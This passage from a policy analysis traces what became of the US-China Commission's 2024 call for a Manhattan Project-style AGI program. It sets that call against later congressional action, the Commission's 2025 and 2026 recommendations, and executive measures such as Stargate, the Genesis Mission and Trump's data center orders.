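Congress had begun work on the successful requests before the Commission made them. Members had proposed bills on outbound investment since 2021 and on de minimis since 2022, and the House passed a version of the BIOSECURE Act two months before the Commission reported. Each bill's sponsors knew the objections and had already rewritten the text to meet some of them. For instance, an early version of the BIOSECURE Act named five companies, but the final version relies on lists that officials can update.

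This also makes it hard to give the Commission credit. Most of these proposals would probably have advanced without its endorsement, though the endorsement may have helped a little, and Kuiken says the Commission suggested the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act. The AGI recommendation was a better test of the Commission's influence because nobody in Congress was already working on it.

Cost also mattered. Ending the de minimis exemption brings in tariff revenue, and rules on buying or investing cost the government little compared with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The adopted measures also gave officials specific tasks, such as collecting a duty, refusing a contract or reviewing an investment. An AGI bill would have needed an agency, a budget, an owner for the finished system and a usable definition of AGI, and the Commission had supplied none of them.

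The recall proposal was cheap, precise and aimed at Chinese sellers who ignore American regulators, but it does not seem to have become law. The proposal to end normal trade relations had sponsors in both chambers and would have brought in revenue. But it would also have raised tariffs on almost everything from China and given Congress back some control over trade, when the president wanted to set tariffs himself and use them in negotiations with Beijing.

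Presidential support therefore probably explains part of the pattern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in 2024 that the incoming Trump administration might adopt some of the Commission's trade measures because it wanted a tougher approach to China. It did adopt the de minimis measure. The *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington explains that the Republican majorities tended to follow a Republican White House on China and did not develop a competing program. It also says Trump was trying to stabilize trade with Beijing. A public race to AGI against China would not have suited that aim, and Congress was unlikely to start one on its own.

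Ten recommendations are too few to show how much each factor mattered, but the steering committee is a useful comparison because it shared the AGI recommendation's subject and differed in most other ways. It had a sponsor on the right committee and a two-page task, cost almost nothing, and was included in the annual defense law. Members of Congress were evidently willing to legislate about AGI when the request was small.

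### Quantum takes AGI's place

In November 2025 the Commission published its next annual report. Its *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) lists 28 recommendations, ten of them key. None of the nine public key recommendations proposes a program to build AGI. The tenth is in a classified annex and, according to the Commission, relates to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", so it may concern AGI.

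In its public request on AI, the Commission asked for tracking technology in advanced chips under export control, so that officials could detect smuggling. It also asked to replace a "sell" model with a "rent" model, under which Chinese customers could use chips above a certain performance level only through the cloud. The companies renting out the chips would have to check who their customers were and report suspicious ones.

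The rental approach responded to the cloud loophole that the Commission had described in 2024. A provider can cut off a customer who rents its chips, but not one who has the chips in a Chinese data center. However, a company can copy a finished model to China, and cutting off its access to the chips afterwards will not remove the model. Much depends on how much computing power a customer may rent, a threshold the Commission left to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

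The proposal that most resembles the AGI recommendation is "Quantum First", a national goal for 2030. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles and could solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. Breaking Defense put the proposal in the headline of its article *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), much as reporters had done with the AGI recommendation a year earlier.

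| | AGI program (2024) | Quantum First (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Systems better than the best people at every task | An advantage in codebreaking and encryption, drug discovery and materials science |
| Deadline | None | 2030 |
| Money | Multiyear contracts, no amount | "Significant funding", no amount |
| Other means | DX rating for supplies | Laboratories, training, a software institute |
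| Lead agency | None | None |
| Stated reason to hurry | "Racing", with no explanation | China is presumed to be racing in secret |

Both proposals are for a national effort to reach a technology before China does, with large sums of public money and nobody named to run it. The quantum proposal is better designed because its three fields give engineers goals that Congress can check, although "advantage" still needs a definition. The Commission also wanted training, laboratories and exchanges with allies, which would be useful even if the United States missed the deadline.

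The Commission also explained the danger of coming second in quantum computing. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most bank transfers, government messages and internet traffic. The first country to have one could read its rivals' secrets, including messages it had intercepted and stored years before. The Commission called the possible consequences of getting there first "irreversible". That is reasonable for secrets a rival has already stored, but less so for future ones, because governments and companies can switch to new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. American officials published the first standards for this encryption in 2024, and the Commission included it in its funding request.

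The evidence for a race was no better than before. The Commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a codebreaking quantum computer, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had made the same kind of weak argument about AGI, though this time the Commission acknowledged that it was presuming. The experts the Commission cited in 2024 thought codebreaking machines were unlikely before 2030, which makes that year an ambitious target for either country.

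Quantum technology also has an easier path through Congress. A 2018 law set up a national quantum program, and members have been trying to renew the law since parts of it expired in 2023. Congress could add the Commission's quantum ideas to a renewal bill, but it had no similar law to renew for the AGI proposal.

In another key recommendation in 2025, the Commission also asked Congress to set a national goal, in this case turning biology into a general-purpose technology by the end of the decade. Federal agencies would make "binding multi-year procurement commitments" to buy products made from biological materials. These commitments resemble the long contracts the Commission had wanted for AI companies, but this time it named the agencies that would lend, buy and set standards.

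### From building AGI to controlling AI

The Commission never withdrew the AGI recommendation. Its March 2026 research paper, *Two Loops*, includes a short guide to AI terms and uses the 2024 report's definition of AGI.

However, the paper's argument weakens the case for a race to AGI. It describes how Chinese companies release open models that factories across the country can adapt and use, producing data that help improve the next AI systems. Because open models need less computing power to run well, this can continue even if export controls keep the best chips out of China. The United States could win the contest to train the most powerful model and still fall behind in manufacturing. A Manhattan Project for AGI would not help much with that, unless AGI arrived soon and could run factories better than China can with its accumulated experience.

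The Commission published its next annual report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November 2026. It makes 30 recommendations and has a full chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack", which covers everything from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the main recommendations and mentions no AGI program among those on AI and chips.

The Commission now wanted controls on Chinese open models in the United States. Anyone using one in critical infrastructure, national security work or a system with sensitive personal data would need an independent security assessment and a permit that expires. Suppliers would also have to disclose more about where a model came from. The rule would be difficult to enforce because developers can modify an open model and rename it. But it is far more specific than the AGI recommendation and covers products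 American companies already use.

For chips, the Commission proposed that companies selling advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. The certification would cover the most advanced silicon wafers, fast memory and the packaging that joins them. The Senate had passed a similar measure, giving American buyers priority, in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. Unlike the AGI recommendation, the new proposal resembles text that senators have already voted for, but it also faces opponents who kept that text out of the law.

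Two days later the House Homeland Security and China committees released their own report on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies used them widely, largely because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that much of this use was hard to track. One group of the report's recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", is close to the Commission's request for disclosure. Another is headed "Build the American Alternative". The chairmen wanted competitive American open models, which companies could build with existing methods and which would do more to win back customers than a secret AGI would.

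Beijing may complicate both plans. The Commission's bulletin of 10 November 2026 reported that China had proposed its own restrictions on exporting its most advanced AI models. If Chinese companies could no longer give away their best models, American users would gradually be left with older ones, and the case for American replacements would strengthen.

Kuiken, who had brought the AGI proposal to his colleagues, was vice chair of the Commission by then. On 3 December he and Leland Miller argued in the press for tighter controls on chip exports. They said China could not make enough chips to meet its own demand, so strong enforcement would still work.

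## What the executive branch did instead

A president can lease federal land, speed up permits, sign contracts and direct money that Congress has already provided, so the executive branch could have started on parts of the AGI recommendation without a new law. After the Commission reported, Joe Biden and Donald Trump both helped companies build data centers, partly justifying this by competition with other countries. Trump's administration also bought AI from several laboratories and began a research program that he compared to the Manhattan Project. None of these actions made acquiring AGI a federal goal.

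### Federal land with conditions

Biden signed his executive order on 14 January 2025, eight weeks after the Commission reported and six days before he left office. In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the secretaries of defense and energy each to look for at least three federal sites where companies could build data centers for "frontier" AI, meaning models about as good as the best of their time, or better. That standard would rise as AI improved, and nobody would have to decide what counted as AGI.

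The Commission wanted the government to pay AI companies, whereas Biden wanted the companies to cover the cost of construction, environmental reviews and new clean power, and to rent the land from the government at market value. He set a target of starting construction by January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

In return for the land, Biden asked for safeguards that the AGI recommendation lacked. Companies on federal sites would have to follow security standards for their model weights and let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute help test their models for serious risks. They would have to report their investors, and the two secretaries could exclude investors on national security grounds. Where procurement law allowed, the companies would also promise the government access to their models for national security work, on market terms or better.

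This was a sensible bargain and cost taxpayers little, but its conditions applied only to companies that chose to build on federal land. Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025, about five months before construction was supposed to begin, so the terms were never properly tested.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank joined him at the White House to present Stargate, a new company. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. The announcement mentioned no federal money. Trump endorsed the project and, as Fortune (2025) reported, promised executive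 orders to secure enough energy for the sites.

Stargate came closer to the Commission's goal than anything the government did itself. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that they wanted to keep developing AI, "and in particular AGI", and called Stargate a critical step toward that. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told the White House audience that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and was not the goal, which suggests he expected to go further.

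OpenAI and SoftBank also promised a "strategic capability" to protect the United States and its allies. But their announcement gave the government no right to use the computing power, inspect the models or set security rules. Biden's order would have required a company with Japanese and Emirati shareholders to report their foreign investment if it built on federal land.

A Stargate site in New Mexico was under construction by September 2026, with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch projects that the site will have as much computing power as about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2028. In August 2026, OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

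In Texas, the difficulty was getting permission to generate power. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's ... Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) describes a November permit for 620 gas engines at another OpenAI campus. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needed, and the state had recently paused approvals of such plants for two months. The governor-elect has said she would pause all data center permits until the state has new rules. A DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies, might have gotten OpenAI the engines sooner, but OpenAI would still have needed the state's permission to run them.

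### A plan and a replacement order

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The law firm Skadden (2025) counted more than 90 near-term federal actions in the plan, under three headings: faster innovation, infrastructure at home, and diplomacy and security abroad. Trump's officials shared the Commission's view of AI as a race, but they assigned many tasks to many agencies and did not choose a single technology to reach first.

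One item in the plan resembles the Commission's request for priority. The White House wanted the Defense Department to negotiate agreements with cloud providers and other companies that would give the military priority access to computing power at existing data centers, but only in a national emergency. The Commission had wanted priority in peacetime, and for the equipment needed to build data centers.

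Trump signed his replacement for Biden's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on the same day. It kept the idea of building on federal land, including military bases, and added faster environmental reviews. A project could qualify if its sponsor committed at least $500 million, if it needed more than 100 megawatts of additional power, or if it protected national security.

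In the order, Trump also told the Commerce Department to start offering financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. Offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a supplier's future output, are the closest thing in the order to the long contracts the Commission wanted. But Trump named no amount, and the whole order depended on money from Congress.

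His approach to supplies had one advantage over the Commission's. The order covers projects to make or install the things data centers need, such as transformers, gas turbines, chips and network switches, which roughly match the Commission's "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A DX rating only changes which orders are filled first, whereas a quick permit for a second transformer factory could eventually increase the supply for everyone. But a factory takes years to build, while a DX order takes effect at once.

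On the day the Commission released its report, commissioner Jacob Helberg had suggested faster permits for data centers. Trump's order is therefore closer to Helberg's remarks than to the recommendation Helberg had voted for.

Trump dropped Biden's conditions. His order required officials to make sure that financial support was consistent with national security, but it set no standards for protecting model weights and did not require companies to agree to model testing. A company could now get federal land, and perhaps federal money, without accepting the obligations Biden had imposed in exchange for land alone.

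### The Pentagon's agreements

Michael Kuiken had said the AGI project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Under each agreement, worth up to $200 million, the company was to develop prototype AI tools for military and office work.

The four agreements took the form Kuiken described but had a different purpose. The Pentagon was paying companies to adapt their models to its needs, and it did not require any of the companies to deliver AGI. OpenAI's agreement was to last about a year, so it gave the company far less assurance than a multiyear contract would have. Together, the four companies could receive at most $800 million, less than 0.2% of what Stargate's backers intended to invest. The agreements could help the military use AI but were far too small to affect when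 anyone builds AGI.

No public record shows that the secretary of defense has given an AI program a DX rating. The Pentagon doesn't announce every rating, and its 2022 list included entries identified only by number, so a classified program could have one. A rating for the whole industry would be hard to hide, because thousands of suppliers would have to comply with it.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump invoked the Manhattan Project on 24 November 2025, a year and five days after the Commission did. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that America was in a race for technology dominance in AI and needed a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

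The effort was meant to apply AI to science. Trump put the Energy Department in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, government research data and AI models for particular scientific fields. Researchers would use it to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

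The order doesn't mention AGI, and the projects the government has chosen are about other things. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, cheaper electricity, nuclear weapons parts and decades of unexamined space data. Genesis is much closer to one part of Anthony Aguirre's "Apollo project", public investment in AI for science, than to the Commission's proposal. Someone could still argue that Genesis is a step toward AGI, since Trump also called for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", and many developers expect AI that does research to lead to AGI.

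Trump also gave instructions on some matters that the Commission had left open. He named a lead department, told the energy secretary to set rules for who owns inventions made under the mission, and required security checks on outside researchers. These are ordinary features of a federal program. Since Trump addressed them for this mission, it is harder to excuse the Commission for leaving them out of its AGI recommendation on the ground that it was too early to decide.

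Funding for the Genesis Mission has grown quickly. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million, mostly for projects at its own laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion. In October the department awarded another $159 million to 12 teams, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). One team is simulating a fusion machine, and another is designing enzymes.

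The contracting news site GovConWire reported that the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, expected its contribution to rise from a little over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to at least $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Much of the larger sum has not yet been appropriated and depends on what Congress does when the current stopgap law runs out.

Members of the House have resisted part of the plan. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked to move $1.2 billion from the Energy Department's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum technology. The House spending bill gave the new office no money and gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the president had requested, according to a House Science Committee background paper. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads Genesis, has denied reports that his office is diverting research money to the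 mission.

In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said he wants Congress to increase research funding and pass a bipartisan law that makes the mission permanent. His position shows why the Commission addressed its recommendation to Congress, since a later president can easily end a project that rests only on an executive order.

The Commission had imagined public money going to AI and cloud companies. Companies have received money from Genesis, but they have also contributed to it. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in support from partners, including computing credits, access to AI models and some direct funding.

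| Action | Goal of acquiring AGI | Public money | Long contracts with AI or cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, January 2025 | No | Companies bear the costs | Land leases |
| Stargate, January 2025 | The companies' own goal | None announced | None with the government |
| Trump's data center order, July 2025 | No | Possible, no amount | Possible promises to buy |
| Pentagon agreements, 2025 | No | Up to $800 million | About a year, for OpenAI |
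| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No | Over $5 billion in commitments | Research partnerships |

### "Super intelligence" by order

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", explaining that the technology was "not artificial, it's super" and that it might sometimes be too super. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using the old term in December.

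The Pentagon adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. In November, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might have caused a failure that grounded flights nationwide. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).

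The order only changed a name and set no goal of building anything. By coincidence, the new official term, "superintelligence," is the usual name for what the Commission's definition of AGI describes. The Energy Department now applies it to software that maps underground reservoirs for geothermal power. Anyone looking for a real superintelligence program in future federal budgets will have to read the project descriptions rather than rely on the term.

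### What private money did not buy

Private investment is so large that the Commission's request for public money now looks mostly unnecessary, at least as a way to speed up development. If Congress had spent about $30 billion in 2026, enough for an entire second Manhattan Project, it would have added less than 5 percent to the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend that year. The $5 billion for Genesis equals about three days of their planned spending.

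Public money could still matter if investors lost confidence, because a long government contract would keep a data center project alive. This is an argument for a guarantee that the government pays out only in a slump, which would be cheaper than a crash program. The government also needs computing power for work that does not attract investors. Tech Policy Press reported that Gil has been particularly vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. More supercomputers for public research would help fill that gap, whether or not anyone is racing to AGI.

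Private spending has done much less for national security. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, but companies own the leading American models, and the government is just one of their many customers. If OpenAI built AGI at a Stargate site, nothing in the project's announcement would give the government control of it.

The models also remain a target for spies. Outside researchers had rated the companies' security well below the level needed to stop a determined state, and the National Security Agency's guidance on protecting models is voluntary. Trump signed a further order on AI and security in June 2026. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins with the cyber defense of military and civilian government systems. Better defenses for those systems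 are worthwhile, but they do not protect a model on a company's servers.

The Commission's program had no security conditions, so it would have paid for more computing power without protecting companies any better against theft. Biden's order, which set such conditions, addressed security more directly and at a small fraction of the cost. A government that wants better security could attach similar conditions to the land, permits and financial support that companies already seek.

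### Did the Commission influence any of this?

Only the Genesis order invokes the Manhattan Project, and Trump didn't need the Commission to suggest the comparison. He pointed out in the order that the Energy Department grew out of the wartime project, and the department still runs laboratories that began as part of it. His allies had drafted an order for a series of military "Manhattan Projects" by July 2024, four months before the Commission reported. Members of his administration also compared Genesis to the Apollo program (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

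The other actions clearly originated elsewhere. Biden based much of his order on a national security memorandum he signed in October 2024, before the Commission's report came out. Stargate's first site in Texas was already under construction when its backers announced the company. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, connects Genesis to the AI Action Plan's promise to create the world's largest collection of scientific data for AI.

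Some administration officials may have read the AGI recommendation, since Axios reported in February 2025 that the commissioners still planned to circulate the report among them. But neither Trump's data center order nor his Genesis order cites the Commission, and no official is known to have credited it with either. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the recommendation had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. They thought most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Federal actions over the next two years were consistent with that goal.

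Helberg, who moved to the State Department, is the most obvious person to have carried the idea into government. But his best-known project there, Pax Silica, depends on cooperation with other countries, which the AGI recommendation did not mention.
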